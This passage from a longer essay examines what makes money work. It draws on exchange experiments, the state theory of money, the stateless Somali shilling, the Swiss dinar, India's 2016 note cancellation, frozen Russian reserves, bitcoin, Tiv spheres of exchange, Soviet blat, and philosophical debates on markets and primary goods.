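They also estimated how many players usually helped partners who had no tokens or credit, since such players make it easier to get by without helping. The share was 22 per cent with a fixed supply of tokens, 33 per cent with unlimited tokens and 45 per cent with records. These estimates only partly support their account. In their model, players can still do better by taking turns than by refusing to help as long as fewer than half the players help partners without tokens or credit, so the records could have worked. The estimates also imply more cooperation with unlimited tokens than with records, but there was less. Some of the difference probably arose because it is hard for eight strangers to settle on the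 same rule.

Kocherlakota's theorem still holds, because it is about what people could do if each expected the others to play their part. The players with records could have done everything that the players with tokens did, but they failed to coordinate on it. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to whether a community that replaced money with a ledger would trade as well as before. That would depend largely on the ledger's rules. A ledger that gave no credit for helping a debtor would create the same incentives as the tokens. Modern bank deposits are close to this, since they are entries in a ledger and banks limit how far an account can be overdrawn.

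Players who had both tokens and records mostly ignored the records. When the person who needed help had a token, players exchanged help for it 67 per cent of the time, almost as often as players who had only tokens. But new players cooperated less when they had both than when they had only tokens, perhaps because they first had to settle which to use.

### Reputation

A reputation is also a record that others consult, though people mostly remember it and pass it on by talking. The balances in the experiment were a very limited kind of reputation, because they were anonymous and did not show whether a player had refused help out of selfishness or because the other player was a free rider. Bigoni and colleagues note that the most effective records in earlier experiments gave some indication of why a person had refused. People also cooperate readily when they can identify their partners and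 deal with them again. The experimenters left these things out because they wanted to study strangers, so their results probably understate what reputation can do among people who know each other.

Reputation seems to work less well as groups grow. The Living Library summarises a paper by Bigoni, Camera and Casari in which players could not see their partners' past conduct. Large groups of strangers cooperated less than small ones until the experimenters introduced tokens, which the players began to use as money. With tokens, groups of 4, 8 and 32 did about equally well. *Partners or Strangers?*, a later paper by the same economists, reports what happened when players could choose between staying in a partnership and joining a larger group. Players without money were reluctant to leave partnerships, even though the larger groups could have paid more. Those who did leave cooperated much less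 than partners did, unless a stable system of money emerged.

A token also works for anyone who holds it, including a thief, even if the seller knows nothing about the buyer, whereas a reputation belongs to one person and is useful only among people who have heard of it. An honest woman who moves to a distant town can take her savings, but she may have to rebuild her reputation.

Even so, people seem to have relied on records before money. In *On the Origin of Money*, Araujo, Bignon and colleagues argue that, contrary to Menger's account, money usually replaced fairly sophisticated credit systems and seldom grew out of barter. Their explanation is that governments may find it easier to tax people who trade with money than those who trade on credit.

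## Enforcement: what the state adds and what it can take away

A state can also give people a reason to want a currency by demanding taxes in it. Someone who owes the government 500 shillings has to get 500 shillings, whatever she thinks of them. The state can support the currency in three other ways. It can make the currency legal tender, which in the narrow sense means that creditors must accept it as payment for existing debts. It can punish forgers. And it can enforce property rights and contracts, so that thieves have to return what they took and banks have to pay what they owe.

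Most governments do all four at once, so it is hard to tell how much each matters. Taxes and legal tender laws mainly raise acceptability. Punishing forgers keeps money scarce, which protects what each unit buys. Enforcing property and contracts improves security of holding, the probability that an agent keeps control of what it has until it wants to use it. The best evidence comes from places where a state collapsed, lost part of its territory or cancelled its own banknotes.

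### The state theory of money and its rival

The German economist Georg Friedrich Knapp argued in 1905 that money is a creation of the state. His view, known as the state theory of money or chartalism, has modern defenders in the economist L. Randall Wray and the sociologist Geoffrey Ingham. The version that starts from taxes has five steps:

1. A state can make nearly everyone in its territory owe it something, and can punish those who do not pay.
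2. The state decides what it will take in payment.
3. People who owe taxes therefore need that thing, and will offer goods or work to get it.
4. People who owe nothing can safely accept it too, because they know that taxpayers want it.
5. So a state can turn an otherwise useless object into money.

*Positively Valued Fiat Money after the Sovereign Disappears*, by Luther and White, quotes the economist Abba Lerner, who wrote in 1947 that a modern state can make anything it chooses generally acceptable as money. Lerner thought a declaration alone would not work, but that "the trick is done" if the state will accept the thing in payment of taxes.

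The first step needs working institutions, since a state that cannot find tax evaders creates little demand for its notes. The third step depends on how much people owe. Ingham puts more weight on debt in general. He argues that money is primarily a unit for measuring what people owe, and that some authority has to set the unit before anyone can owe an amount in it. Luther and White add that chartalists trace even commodity money to the power to tax, which contradicts Menger's account of traders settling on it by themselves.

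The search model supports part of the theory. Luther and White describe versions in which some traders are government agents who follow instructions about what to accept. In the earlier worked example, a seller should accept money if others do so more than 12.5 per cent of the time. Suppose 15 per cent of sellers are officials who always accept it. Even if every private seller refused money, a holder could spend it often enough to make accepting it worthwhile. Private sellers would therefore start to accept it too, so there would no longer be an equilibrium in which nobody accepts money.

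This shows that a big enough government can make notes circulate. Luther and White accept that, but deny that a government is always necessary. Their rival explanation is custom, the habit of accepting what others have long accepted. A government may have to launch the currency, but the share of government agents needed to keep it going falls as people get used to it, and can reach zero. On the strong form of the state theory, that share never reaches zero. The two views therefore differ on what happens to an established currency when its government disappears.

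### Somalia after 1991

President Siad Barre fled Mogadishu in January 1991, after more than four years of civil war, and no national government replaced his. Looters wrecked the central bank. Somalis had used shilling notes since 1962, when the government exchanged them for an older currency at a rate of one to one. The designs had changed little since then.

People went on using shillings. In March 1992 a dollar cost 3,800 shillings. People often made large payments in dollars or other foreign currencies, with shillings for change, but small traders and poorer households still did most of their buying and selling in shillings.

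Two regional governments complicate the test. Somaliland, in the north-west, declared independence in May 1991 and treated the shilling as legal tender until January 1995, when its own notes replaced it. Puntland, in the north-east, declared autonomy in August 1998 and later imported shillings to issue. Luther and White therefore rely on the two periods when neither government could have been supporting the currency, January to May 1991 and January 1995 to August 1998. They also doubt that Somaliland's support mattered much. A new government would presumably have preferred to profit from issuing its own notes from the start, so Somaliland probably accepted the shilling because the public already did.

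Custom explains more easily than militia tolls why factions that were fighting one another would all have wanted the same notes. Militias ran much of the country, and a defender of the state theory could argue that a militia collecting tolls in shillings does what a tax office does. But the tolls would have to have been large enough to support the currency across the country. It is harder to rule out that people held shillings partly because they expected a future government to honour them.

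Nobody punished forgers in stateless Somalia. The faction leader Mohammed Farah Aideed ordered about 165 billion shillings from a Canadian printer in 1996, and Mogadishu businessmen imported another 60 billion in 2001. Luther and White cite an estimate of 481 billion unofficial shillings in all. According to Luther's later article, *The Monetary Mechanism of Stateless Somalia*, the value of the largest note fell from 30 US cents in 1991 to 3 cents in 2008.

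The fall eventually stopped because printing notes abroad and shipping them home cost money. Each new shipment lowered what a note would buy, until forgery was no longer profitable because a note bought no more than it cost to make. Forgers could have escaped this limit by printing larger denominations, but Somalis accepted only those that had existed before 1991, as Luther and White explain in a passage quoted in Macro Market Musings' *From Government Fiat Money to Private Commodity Money* (2013). Mubarak (2002) calls the result "pure commodity money" in *A Case of Private Supply of Money in Stateless Somalia*. Nobody wanted the paper for its own sake, so it was still fiat money in the sense used here, but its value had come to depend on the cost of making more.

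By 2017, genuine and forged 1,000-shilling notes were both worth about 4 US cents, according to the blog Moneyness (2017), so a $100 purchase took 2,500 notes. Without punishment for forgery, people could still buy vegetables with shillings, but the currency became a poor store of value. Anyone who held the largest notes from 1991 to 2008 lost nine-tenths of their dollar value.

Somali traders also had to work without state courts. *Stateless economics*, a working paper from the Danish Institute for International Studies, finds that informal practices based on trust and barter kept livestock exports going after 1991, though with important market failures. Some of the trade that continued without state enforcement therefore relied on arrangements other than money.

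### The Swiss dinar

Iraq offers a second test, with less forgery. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Kurdish north was effectively separate from the territory Saddam Hussein controlled. Sanctions stopped his government from importing banknotes, so it printed poor-quality ones at home to cover its deficits. In May 1993 its central bank withdrew the old 25-dinar note and gave people three weeks to exchange it. People in the north could not exchange theirs and kept using the old notes, which they called Swiss dinars because the printing plates came from Switzerland.

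*The Institutions of Monetary Policy* (King 2004), a lecture King gave as governor of the Bank of England, compares the two currencies. In the south, the face value of cash in circulation rose from 22 billion dinars at the end of 1991 to 584 billion four years later, and inflation averaged about 250 per cent a year. In the north, nobody could issue more Swiss dinars, so the supply stayed fixed or shrank slowly as notes wore out. By 2003 one Swiss dinar was worth around 300 Saddam dinars.

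The Swiss dinar had no central bank or legal tender law behind it, but there were very few forgeries because the notes were hard to copy. In the south, the 10,000-dinar note was made with primitive technology and attracted so many forgers that it traded at a discount to smaller notes. Good printing can evidently replace some of the policing needed to prevent forgery.

King's lecture is weaker evidence against the tax argument. The north had a Kurdish regional government, whose prime minister said it had no currency of its own. But a government can collect taxes in a currency it does not issue, and King does not discuss whether this one did.

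Custom cannot easily explain why the Swiss dinar then rose against the dollar. A dollar cost about 18 Swiss dinars in May 2002 and about 6 a year later, after the invasion had removed Saddam. The notes had tripled in dollar value, although northerners were no more used to them than before and there was no new issuer. King attributes the rise to two expectations: that the north would stay out of Saddam's control, and that a future Iraqi authority would back the notes. As evidence, he points out that the dinar rose along with the price of a betting contract that paid out if Saddam fell by the end of June 2003. Later in the year, the price of a similar contract on Saddam's capture fell, and the dinar fell too.

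Two prices can move together for other reasons, but the expectation turned out to be right. In July 2003 the American-led administration announced that it would exchange each Swiss dinar for the equivalent of 150 Saddam dinars. This was about half the peak rate, but still generous relative to the cost of living. At 128 Saddam dinars to the Swiss dinar, an engineer would have earned the same in both regions, and at 100 his shoes would have cost the same.

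So a currency can benefit from the expectation that a future state will support it. This also limits what we can conclude from Somalia, since nobody recorded what Somalis expected of a future government. The Swiss dinar shows that money can work without current state support, but its rise in value suggests that expected future support adds a good deal to what it is worth.

### India cancels its banknotes

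At 8.15 pm on 8 November 2016, India's prime minister announced on television that 500- and 1,000-rupee notes would stop being legal tender at midnight. The government wanted to catch people with undeclared wealth, reduce corruption and remove forged notes. Chodorow-Reich, Gopinath and colleagues calculate in *Cash and the Economy* that these notes made up 86 per cent of the currency by value. The government had printed few replacements in order to keep the plan secret, so the cash people could spend fell by 75 per cent overnight.

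People could still deposit the old notes in banks, in most cases until the end of December. But at first they could withdraw no more than 20,000 rupees (about $300) a week, and no more than 2,000 a day from a cash machine. The government made exceptions, including for weddings, and lifted the limits at the end of January.

Chodorow-Reich and colleagues measured the effect by comparing districts that received new notes quickly with districts that had to wait. They argue that which districts had to wait was close to random with respect to the local economy. Since India has no frequent official figures for output by district, they used satellite images of night-time lights and a household survey of employment. The worst-hit tenth of districts did about 4 percentage points worse than those where the shortage was mild. Adding up the districts, they estimate that the shortage reduced national economic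 activity by at least 3 per cent in November and December, and cut growth for the quarter by at least 2 percentage points. The effect faded over the next few months as new notes arrived.

Payments by card and by e-wallet, an app that holds a balance for spending, rose faster where cash was scarcer. This is evidence against a general slump in the harder-hit districts as the cause of the pattern, since a slump should have reduced those payments too. The estimate is a minimum because a cash shortage in one district also hurts neighbours that trade with it, and a comparison between districts misses that harm.

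The fall in output was small compared with the fall in cash. Between the same two groups of districts, the share of currency replaced differed by about 50 percentage points. People seem to have found other ways to pay, perhaps including credit from shopkeepers who knew them. Sellers took card and e-wallet payments, even though these were not legal tender, because they expected banks and payment companies to hand over the money. Courts could still enforce those companies' obligations.

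Somalis kept accepting notes after their state had collapsed, whereas Indians had to stop using familiar notes for most transactions within hours. Custom does little to keep notes in use when a functioning government announces an end date. Indians knew that the old notes would soon be worthless and that banks would credit them in full until then, so it made sense to deposit them, and about 99 per cent came back. Iraq's central bank had also cancelled a banknote, but its orders had no force in the north, and people there had no way to exchange their notes. Declaring notes void works only where the state can offer people something better or stop them from using the old ones.

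### Security of holding

The Indians who lined up at cash machines had lost none of the money in their accounts. A bank balance is a debt the bank owes its customer. When a woman deposits a 500-rupee note, the note becomes the bank's, and the bank owes her 500 rupees. When she pays a shop by card, she tells her bank to reduce what it owes her and to see that the shop's bank owes the shop more. If her bank refuses, the payment fails, even if the shop was willing to sell. Paying with a banknote involves no third party at the moment of payment.

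A bank that refuses to pay a depositor normally has to answer to a court, but the state that runs the court can also order the bank to refuse. How secure her deposit is therefore depends on her standing with the authorities, and a shopkeeper's willingness to take her money doesn't protect it. Cash is less exposed, though a thief or a soldier can take it. King notes that Saddam's government seized cash that banks were holding.

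The search model suggests how this risk affects everyone else. If money holders risk losing their unit in each period while the total in circulation stays the same, the risk adds to the discount rate, as if people had become more impatient. With the earlier numbers, a risk of 5 per cent a period raises the threshold for accepting money from 12.5 to 15 per cent, and a risk of 25 per cent raises it to 25 per cent. A currency that everyone already accepts can survive this, though it is worth less to hold, but one that is just starting may not. Consistent with this, Babutsidze and colleagues found that players accepted tokens less often when the experimenters confiscated some.

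The currency hardly suffers when only one holder faces the risk. The largest current example is the Russian central bank. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments froze Russian assets worth about €260 billion, of which about €190 billion sit at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and governments, according to Meduza's *Euroclear rejects Moscow ruling seeking massive damages, keeps Russian assets frozen* (2026). When the frozen bonds pay interest or mature, Euroclear receives the money but is not allowed to pass it on. Euroclear's *Results for the first half year ended 30 June 2026* (2026) put sanctioned Russian assets of all kinds at €202 billion, out of a balance sheet of €241 billion.

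The Russian central bank cannot use its assets at Euroclear, even though euros are as acceptable as ever and Euroclear does not deny holding the assets. Meanwhile, others benefit from them. Euroclear's *Results for the year ending 31 December 2025* (2026) reports that the company earned €5 billion in interest on the sanctioned assets in 2025 and set aside €3.3 billion of it for an EU levy that supports Ukraine.

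Until late 2025, the freeze depended on sanctions that all EU members had to renew every six months. That December, the EU adopted a regulation that prohibits transfers on a separate legal basis, so the assets would stay where they are even if the sanctions lapsed (Mayer Brown, 2025). *From Security to Economics* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) argues that the EU exceeded its authority by using an economic power for a matter of foreign policy.

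EU governments have frozen the Russian assets but have so far not agreed to spend them. Belgium feared it would be left to face Russian legal claims, and in late 2025 the members settled on an ordinary loan of €90 billion for Ukraine instead. The Insider's *EU renews work on plan to use frozen €200 billion* (2026) describes a new attempt in September 2026, including a proposal to move the assets from Euroclear to a separate EU body. In November the EU's ambassador to Ukraine said bringing the assets into talks on the next long-term budget would make those talks impossible. Shandra (2026), in *EU ambassador says Russia's frozen assets will stay off the table*, reports that the European Commission proposed another loan, of €45 billion, on the same day.

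Russia's central bank sued Euroclear in Moscow, and in May 2026 the court ordered Euroclear to pay it 18.17 trillion roubles, or about €200 billion. An appeals court rejected Euroclear's challenge in July, according to Meduza's *Moscow appeals court upholds 18.17-trillion-ruble order against Euroclear* (2026). The assets in Belgium did not move, and the central bank still cannot spend them, because a judgment is useful only where someone will enforce it.

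### What cryptocurrency changes

Bitcoin has no issuer who could refuse to pay. Its holder controls a secret number, called a private key, needed to sign a payment. Computers belonging to many separate operators check the signature and add the payment to the blockchain. Because no bank owes the holder the coins, a court cannot get them by ordering a bank to hand them over. The court has to obtain the key or pressure the person who has it.

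Bitcoin holders depend less on institutions and more on their own care, which protects them from some risks and exposes them to others. A bank can sometimes reverse a fraudulent payment, but nobody can reverse a bitcoin payment without the recipient's key. A holder who loses her own key loses the coins, and she has no bank to turn to and no contract to enforce.

Bitcoin is still useful for payment only if sellers accept it. A landlord who wants rupees will turn down bitcoin however securely the tenant holds it, and the tenant then has to sell some for rupees, often through an exchange. An exchange is a company and, like a bank, can close an account or obey an order to freeze it. Customers who leave their coins with an exchange have a claim on the exchange rather than holding the coins themselves. Stablecoins also depend on an issuer, which promises to redeem them for ordinary money. Tether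 and Circle, which issue the best-known dollar stablecoins, can block those held at particular addresses.

Bitcoin counts against the claim that only taxes can give fiat money its value. Nexus Codex's *Orphaned currency* (2013) points out that bitcoin circulates even though people do not pay their taxes with it. No state launched it either, which makes it a harder case for the theory than the Somali shilling. But many people value bitcoin partly because they can exchange it for state-supported currencies, so its success does not show that money would work as well without them.

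### Which functions are dispensable

| Case | What the money did without | What limits the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Somali shilling | Taxes, legal tender, punishment of forgers | Nearly thirty years of state support came first, and the notes lost most of their value |
| Swiss dinar | Legal tender, an issuer | Taxes in the north may have helped, as did hopes of future backing |
| Card and e-wallet payments in India | Legal tender | Banks and courts still enforced the claims |
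| Bitcoin | Taxes, legal tender, punishment of forgers | Much of its use depends on exchange for state currencies |

Legal tender status is the easiest of the four to do without. Taxes seem to matter more for launching a currency than for keeping it in use. Punishing forgers is unnecessary if copying is difficult, as with the Swiss dinar, or impossible, as with bitcoin, where the network rejects a coin its holder has already spent. If copying is easy, people may keep accepting the money, but they would be unwise to save it.

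None of these cases shows that money in general can work without the enforcement of property and contracts. Banknotes can circulate where clans or neighbours provide some protection, as they must have done in much of Somalia. But a bank deposit is only a contract, and the frozen Russian reserves show that it is worth little to an owner whom the relevant courts will not help, even when everyone else can spend the same currency freely.

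## Purchasing range: money helps only with what is for sale

Even someone whose money is secure and whom every seller will serve can buy only what is for sale. The Reichsmarks in the camps Radford described were genuine, but the canteen had little to sell for them. An agent's purchasing range is the share of the things it might want that are for sale to it, which is separate from how much it can afford. A lottery winner and a cleaner in the same town have much the same purchasing range, though the winner can afford far more of the things in it.

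Purchasing range is also separate from fungibility. Reichsmarks were perfectly fungible, since any one was as good as another, but they were nearly useless. Hand-rolled cigarettes were less fungible, since sellers examined each one, but they bought most of what was for sale in the camp. Even ordinary cash is slightly less fungible than it looks. Röschenthaler (2010), in *Tauschsphären* (German for "spheres of exchange"), illustrates this with the difficulty of buying a newspaper with a 500-euro note or a car with a sack of one-cent coins.

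In the search model, a narrow purchasing range has much the same effect as low acceptability. Suppose every seller accepts money, but the rules allow a sale in only half of the meetings in which a holder finds something she wants. With the earlier numbers, the value of holding a unit of money falls from 4.67 to 2.64. If the rules allowed a sale in fewer than 12.5 per cent of those meetings, sellers would do better to refuse money.

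But the model assumes that a buyer who fails to get one good will be just as happy with the next. A person who wants a particular thing that nobody is allowed to sell gains nothing by waiting for another seller. A narrow range of goods for sale therefore hurts some agents much more than others, depending on what they want.

### The three spheres of the Tiv

Anthropologists' standard example of money with a limited range comes from the Tiv, a farming people in what is now Nigeria. In *The Impact of Money on an African Subsistence Economy*, Bohannan (1959) argued that the Tiv economy had three spheres of exchange before colonial rule. People normally exchanged a good only for others in the same sphere. Röschenthaler describes what each sphere contained, as does Ugwu (2023) in *Nigerian Traditional Economy in the Ethnography of Paul Bohannan*.

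| Sphere | Contents | How people exchanged them |
|---|---|---|
| Subsistence | Yams, cereals, vegetables, chickens, goats, pots, farm tools | As gifts, or by barter in markets |
| Prestige | Cattle, horses, slaves, white cloth, brass rods, medicines, ritual offices | Mostly outside markets, often for rods or cloth |
| Marriage | Rights over people other than slaves, mainly women and children | By trading brides between kin groups |

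The brass rods were a kind of money, because the Tiv stated the prices of slaves and cattle in them. But people did not ordinarily use them to buy food. The separation also affected where people traded. Igbo merchants from the south once brought two horses to a Tiv market, and according to Röschenthaler this seemed so odd that nobody bought them.

Bohannan called an exchange within a sphere a conveyance, and an exchange between spheres a conversion. Conveyances were morally neutral. A man who turned food into rods, or rods into a marriage, earned respect, and people said he had a strong heart. Someone who made the reverse exchange lost face, so a family short of food would ask relatives for help before selling a cow.

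Some of the separation came from the physical properties of the goods. Keith Hart, reprinted in Savage Minds' *Anthro Classics Online* (2010), notes that food is bulky, cheap and quick to rot, and asks how many peas it would take to buy a slave. A farmer could not easily save up surplus yams until they were worth a cow.

Colonial coins removed this obstacle. In *Money*, Truitt (2020) recounts that British officials treated the rods as money and set an exchange rate between them and the coins. A young man could now sell small amounts of anything, keep the proceeds, and use them to marry without relying on his elders. Traders began to truck food to distant markets, marriage payments rose, and the elders cursed money. Bohannan agreed with them that money was breaking up the old order.

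Hart objects that this account treats the technical properties of money as enough to undermine a way of life, and ignores the politics of colonial rule. At the urging of missionaries, the British had banned marriage by exchange and allowed only marriages in which the groom's family made a payment. They also demanded taxes, for which men needed cash. In Röschenthaler's summary of their criticism, Maurice Bloch and Jonathan Parry give more weight to young men's new access to paid work. The Tiv also kept some things out of the market. Land was still not for sale in the 1950s, although it was becoming scarce.

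Among the Lele, in what was then the Belgian Congo, young men could earn francs but could not use them for marriage payments, because the elders insisted on goods such as raffia cloth. Older men wove this cloth or received it from others, and younger men had to borrow it from them. The anthropologist Mary Douglas, who studied the Lele, argued that the elders would have lost control over marriage if they had accepted cash. A young man could therefore use francs to get what he wanted only if the people who controlled it accepted them.

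### How firm were the barriers?

Bohannan's account allowed for conversions, at least in emergencies, and later writers thought the barriers were weaker still. Bohannan had argued that rods were too valuable for everyday purchases because nobody could divide them, and Douglas compared them to ration coupons for status. But in *Currency, Credit and Capitalism on the Cross River in the pre-colonial era*, Latham (1971) found that people elsewhere in the region that used rods divided them into wires, which they spent on everyday goods. Someone who saved enough wires could exchange them for rods and use those to buy prestige goods and offices.

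Robisheaux (1977), in *History and Economic Anthropology*, reports that other historians of West Africa found that gold and cowrie shells served as general-purpose currencies, with flexible exchange rates between them. Latham's evidence on wires comes mainly from the neighbours of the Tiv, so the Tiv may have been stricter. Still, this evidence makes it unlikely that the range of things a rod could buy was narrow because of any property of brass.

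Jane Guyer's book *Marginal Gains* (2004) raises a different doubt. Some of the rods came from Europe and travelled across the region as people exchanged them for assets that were safer or lasted longer. A Tiv man who refused to spend rods on yams may have been saving them for a better trade with another group. An observer would find it hard to tell whether buying the yams was forbidden or just a poor bargain. The difference matters to the buyer, because he can accept a poor bargain if he is hungry enough.

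Guyer had earlier examined an unusually broad set of purchases, made by collectors who travelled along the Congo and Ubangi rivers in the first two decades of the twentieth century to buy objects for museums in Europe and America. They bought canoes, fishing nets, charms, house posts, recordings of songs and impressions of people's teeth. They also had to buy local currencies to pay wages. Guyer (1992), in *"Peripheral Markets" and the purchase of museum collections*, notes that the most obvious things they did not acquire were offices, titles, dances, land and rights in people.

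Collectors may not have tried to buy some of these, such as a chief's office, which would be hard to display. But some people in the wider region could buy offices. The traders Latham describes bought them with rods, and the Tiv bought ritual offices from the neighbouring Jukun. Purchasing range thus depends on who is buying. A local man with the right relatives could buy a title that a foreigner probably could not, even with plenty of currency.

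### Roubles, queues and blat

Soviet shops had to accept the country's single official currency, and the state set most prices, but goods were hard to find. In *Economics of Shortage* (1980), the Hungarian economist János Kornai argued that shortages were a normal result of how socialist economies worked. A state firm that made a loss could expect the government to rescue it, which Kornai called a soft budget constraint. Its managers therefore had little reason to stop buying materials when they became expensive, and good reason to hoard them. Firms' demand for inputs was almost unlimited, and prices did not rise enough to restrain it.

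Households had to live within their incomes, but they faced the same shortages. Kornai writes that when a shop had run out of something, a shopper could buy a less desirable substitute, join a queue, search other shops, or give up and keep her money. Queuing and searching took time, so someone with free time could do better than someone with a larger salary. In East Germany, buyers who could afford a Trabant car usually waited more than ten years for one.

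Soviet firms could buy an even narrower range of things. They held most of their roubles as bank balances, which they could spend only on purchases that the plan authorised. They could withdraw cash only for wages and small expenses. So a factory could have millions of roubles in its account and still be unable to buy a lorry that the planners had assigned to someone else.

People got round shortages through *blat*, the use of personal connections to obtain scarce goods or avoid official procedures. *Russia's Economy of Favours* (1998), by the sociologist Alena Ledeneva, reconstructs how it worked from interviews. A shop assistant might put aside a pair of boots for a doctor, who would later find a hospital bed for the assistant's mother. The return favour could come much later, or from a friend of a friend. Unlike a bribe, blat depended on a continuing relationship. People tended to describe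 their own dealings as helping friends and other people's as blat. Rank also gave access to goods, since senior officials could use shops that were closed to everyone else.

The Russian proverb that a hundred friends are better than a hundred roubles is roughly right, but the doctor needed both to get her boots. Connections gave her access to goods, and she usually paid the state price for them. Roubles alone could buy food in the collective-farm markets, where farmers legally charged higher prices, and much else on the black market. Because blat and roubles were often used together, we can't measure how useful either was by listing what people obtained with it.

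Most price controls in Russia ended in January 1992, and goods came back to the shops. Consumer prices rose about twenty-six-fold that year. Roubles could now buy many more kinds of things, though each rouble bought much less, so purchasing range grew while people's savings became almost worthless. Ledeneva found that connections lost most of their importance for buying food and clothes, but remained useful for getting jobs, loans and licences. This change did not require Russians to have new goals, because the things they had needed friends to obtain were now for sale.

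### Sales that people forbid, and sales that spoil the good

Market economies also keep some things off the market. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the political philosopher Michael Walzer lists fourteen kinds of blocked exchange, which are things a society does not let people trade for money. They include human beings, votes, verdicts, political offices, prizes, and love and friendship. He also discusses a block that failed during the American Civil War, when men drafted into the Union army could pay 300 dollars to stay at home. Resentment of this contributed to riots.

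Walzer argues that goods have different social meanings, which determine how people should distribute them. Medicine should go to the sick and honours to those who deserve them. Money should buy only the goods that a community regards as commodities. He worries more about rich people using their money to get everything else than about their having more of it.

What money can buy has changed over time and differs between countries. British army officers bought their commissions until 1871, and Iran now allows people to sell a kidney, which most countries forbid. Illegal sellers may still offer what the law prohibits, at a higher price and with more risk. Other arrangements make a sale difficult to complete. A secret ballot, for example, gives someone who buys a vote no easy way to check how the seller voted.

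Friendship is not for sale either, but for a different reason, because paying for it destroys what the buyer wants. Michael Sandel points out in *What Money Can't Buy* (2012) that a bought kidney still works, whereas a paid friend is not quite what we wanted. The same is true of a Nobel Prize, since a rich collector can buy the medal at auction but cannot become a laureate that way. No change in the law could make friendship or the honour purchasable.

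Sandel holds that payment can also damage goods that survive being sold, by changing how people regard them. He cites, among other cases, a 1993 survey in which the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of a Swiss community whether they would accept a nuclear waste site there. Of those asked, 51 per cent agreed, but agreement fell to 25 per cent when the economists added an offer of yearly payments. The question was hypothetical, but the result is surprising if money can only add to a person's reasons for agreeing. Many residents seem to have seen accepting the site as a civic duty and the money as a bribe.

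Debra Satz thinks arguments about the meaning of goods are a weak basis for banning sales, since people disagree about those meanings. In *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale* (2010), she instead looks at how a market affects the people in it and around it: whether sellers are desperate, whether they understand what they are agreeing to, and whether the trade causes extreme harm to individuals or society. Giving buyers a wider range can leave other people with fewer choices. Where legal kidney sales are common, for example, moneylenders may treat a kidney as security for a loan, so a borrower who wants to keep both kidneys could find it harder to get credit.

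Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski defend much wider markets in *Markets Without Limits* (2016). Their principle is that if people may do something for free, they may do it for money. In their view, murder for hire is wrong only because murder is wrong. They reply to Sandel that the meaning of a payment is a convention, and that people should change the convention if it leads to deaths, as they think the ban on paying for kidneys does.

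A story that Röschenthaler repeats from Hart illustrates how the meaning of giving money varies with convention. A Ghanaian student explained that at home a young man might leave money for a woman after spending the night with her, as a gift and a sign of esteem. When he did this with a visiting American, she was furious and asked whether he thought she was a prostitute.

Conventions may be harder to change than Brennan and Jaworski suggest, since one person cannot change them alone. A buyer has to deal with the meanings that other people currently give to payment. In a remark reprinted on Savage Minds, Hart observes that a street trader will not get his son into Eton no matter how many oranges he sells. Eton requires very high fees, but it also chooses its pupils. The remark is part of Hart's case that Western societies have spheres of exchange too.

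### Earmarked money

Households often don't treat all their money as interchangeable. The sociologist Viviana Zelizer calls this earmarking, and *The Social Meaning of Money* (1994) documents it in the United States between the 1870s and the 1930s. Married men earned a "family wage" for supporting a household, while women's money counted as "pin money" for incidental expenses, even when they had earned it as wages, as Truitt notes in her summary. A dollar from a wife's job bought as much at the grocer's as a dollar from her husband's, but the family expected to spend them differently.

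Zelizer also describes a study of prostitutes in Oslo who budgeted their welfare payments carefully for rent and bills, and spent what they earned from prostitution on drink, drugs and clothes. In Kenya, some farmers regarded the proceeds of selling land as "bitter money" that would do them no good in the long run. In both cases, where the money came from limited what people thought it was for.

A family with an urgent bill will often raid the holiday fund, but these habits can be strong enough to show up in large data sets. In *How Are SNAP Benefits Spent?* (2018), the economists Justine Hastings and Jesse Shapiro used records from an American grocery chain to study food stamps, which people can spend only on food. Most recipients spend more on food than the benefits cover, so they could use the stamps for groceries they would have bought anyway and spend the cash they saved on something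 else. For them, an extra dollar of stamps should have the same effect as an extra dollar of cash. But households spent 50 to 60 cents of each extra dollar of benefits on food, compared with about 10 cents of each extra dollar of cash.

Fungibility is thus partly a social practice. Sellers accept any banknote, but a husband, a congregation or the holder's own conscience may still limit what some of the money is spent on. An agent with no such attachments and nobody to answer to could use the same income for more purposes than most people do.

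### Income and wealth as all-purpose means

The best-known philosophical claim that money is useful to nearly everyone comes from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls asks which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own position in it or what they would want from life. So that they can still compare outcomes, he gives them a list of primary goods, which he presumes every rational person wants, whatever else they want. The list includes rights, liberties, opportunities, the social bases of self-respect, and income and wealth.

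Adina Schwartz replied in *Moral Neutrality and Primary Goods* (1973) with the example of a socialist who follows the early writings of Marx. The socialist believes that a good life consists in fulfilling work, and that wealth beyond a modest level gets in the way by making people care about possessions. She would rather live in a society that offered less wealth. Rawls had said that nobody has to accept a larger share than they want, but this does not quite answer her, because giving away her own money would not stop the people around her from being preoccupied with theirs.

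Thomas Nagel made a related objection the same year in *Rawls on Justice*. Primary goods are very useful for plans that individuals can pursue separately, such as collecting paintings or learning to sail. They are less useful to someone whose idea of a good life requires a particular kind of community or particular economic relations between people, because these cannot be bought. Nagel argued that Rawls's use of primary goods to measure everyone's prospects appeared neutral but favoured individualistic plans of life.

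Rawls answered in *Fairness to Goodness* (1975) that wealth need not mean private riches. Churches, universities and other associations also hold wealth, which people use to pursue communal or spiritual aims. This reply works better for a monastery that needs a roof than for Schwartz's socialist, whose goal concerns how everyone around her lives. Money is still useful for a great many plans, but the objections show that its usefulness is uneven even in a society where almost everything is for sale.

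Amartya Sen's 1979 lecture *Equality of What?* points out that a person with a disability may be able to do much less with the same income than a neighbour who wants the same things. Suppose each has 1,000 pounds a month and wants to visit friends across town. The neighbour pays two pounds for the bus, while the other person uses a wheelchair, cannot board the bus, and pays twenty pounds for a taxi. Sen concludes that we should look at what people are able to do and be, which he calls their capabilities, because people turn goods into capabilities at different rates.

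Those rates depend on institutions as well as bodies. If the city buys buses with ramps, the second traveller's two pounds will take her as far as her neighbour's, even though her income, goal and body have not changed. Sen's later work adds examples that depend on custom, including one from Adam Smith, who remarked that a labourer in eighteenth-century Britain would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, though the Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen. Where custom demands more, a poor person has to spend more to be equally respectable.

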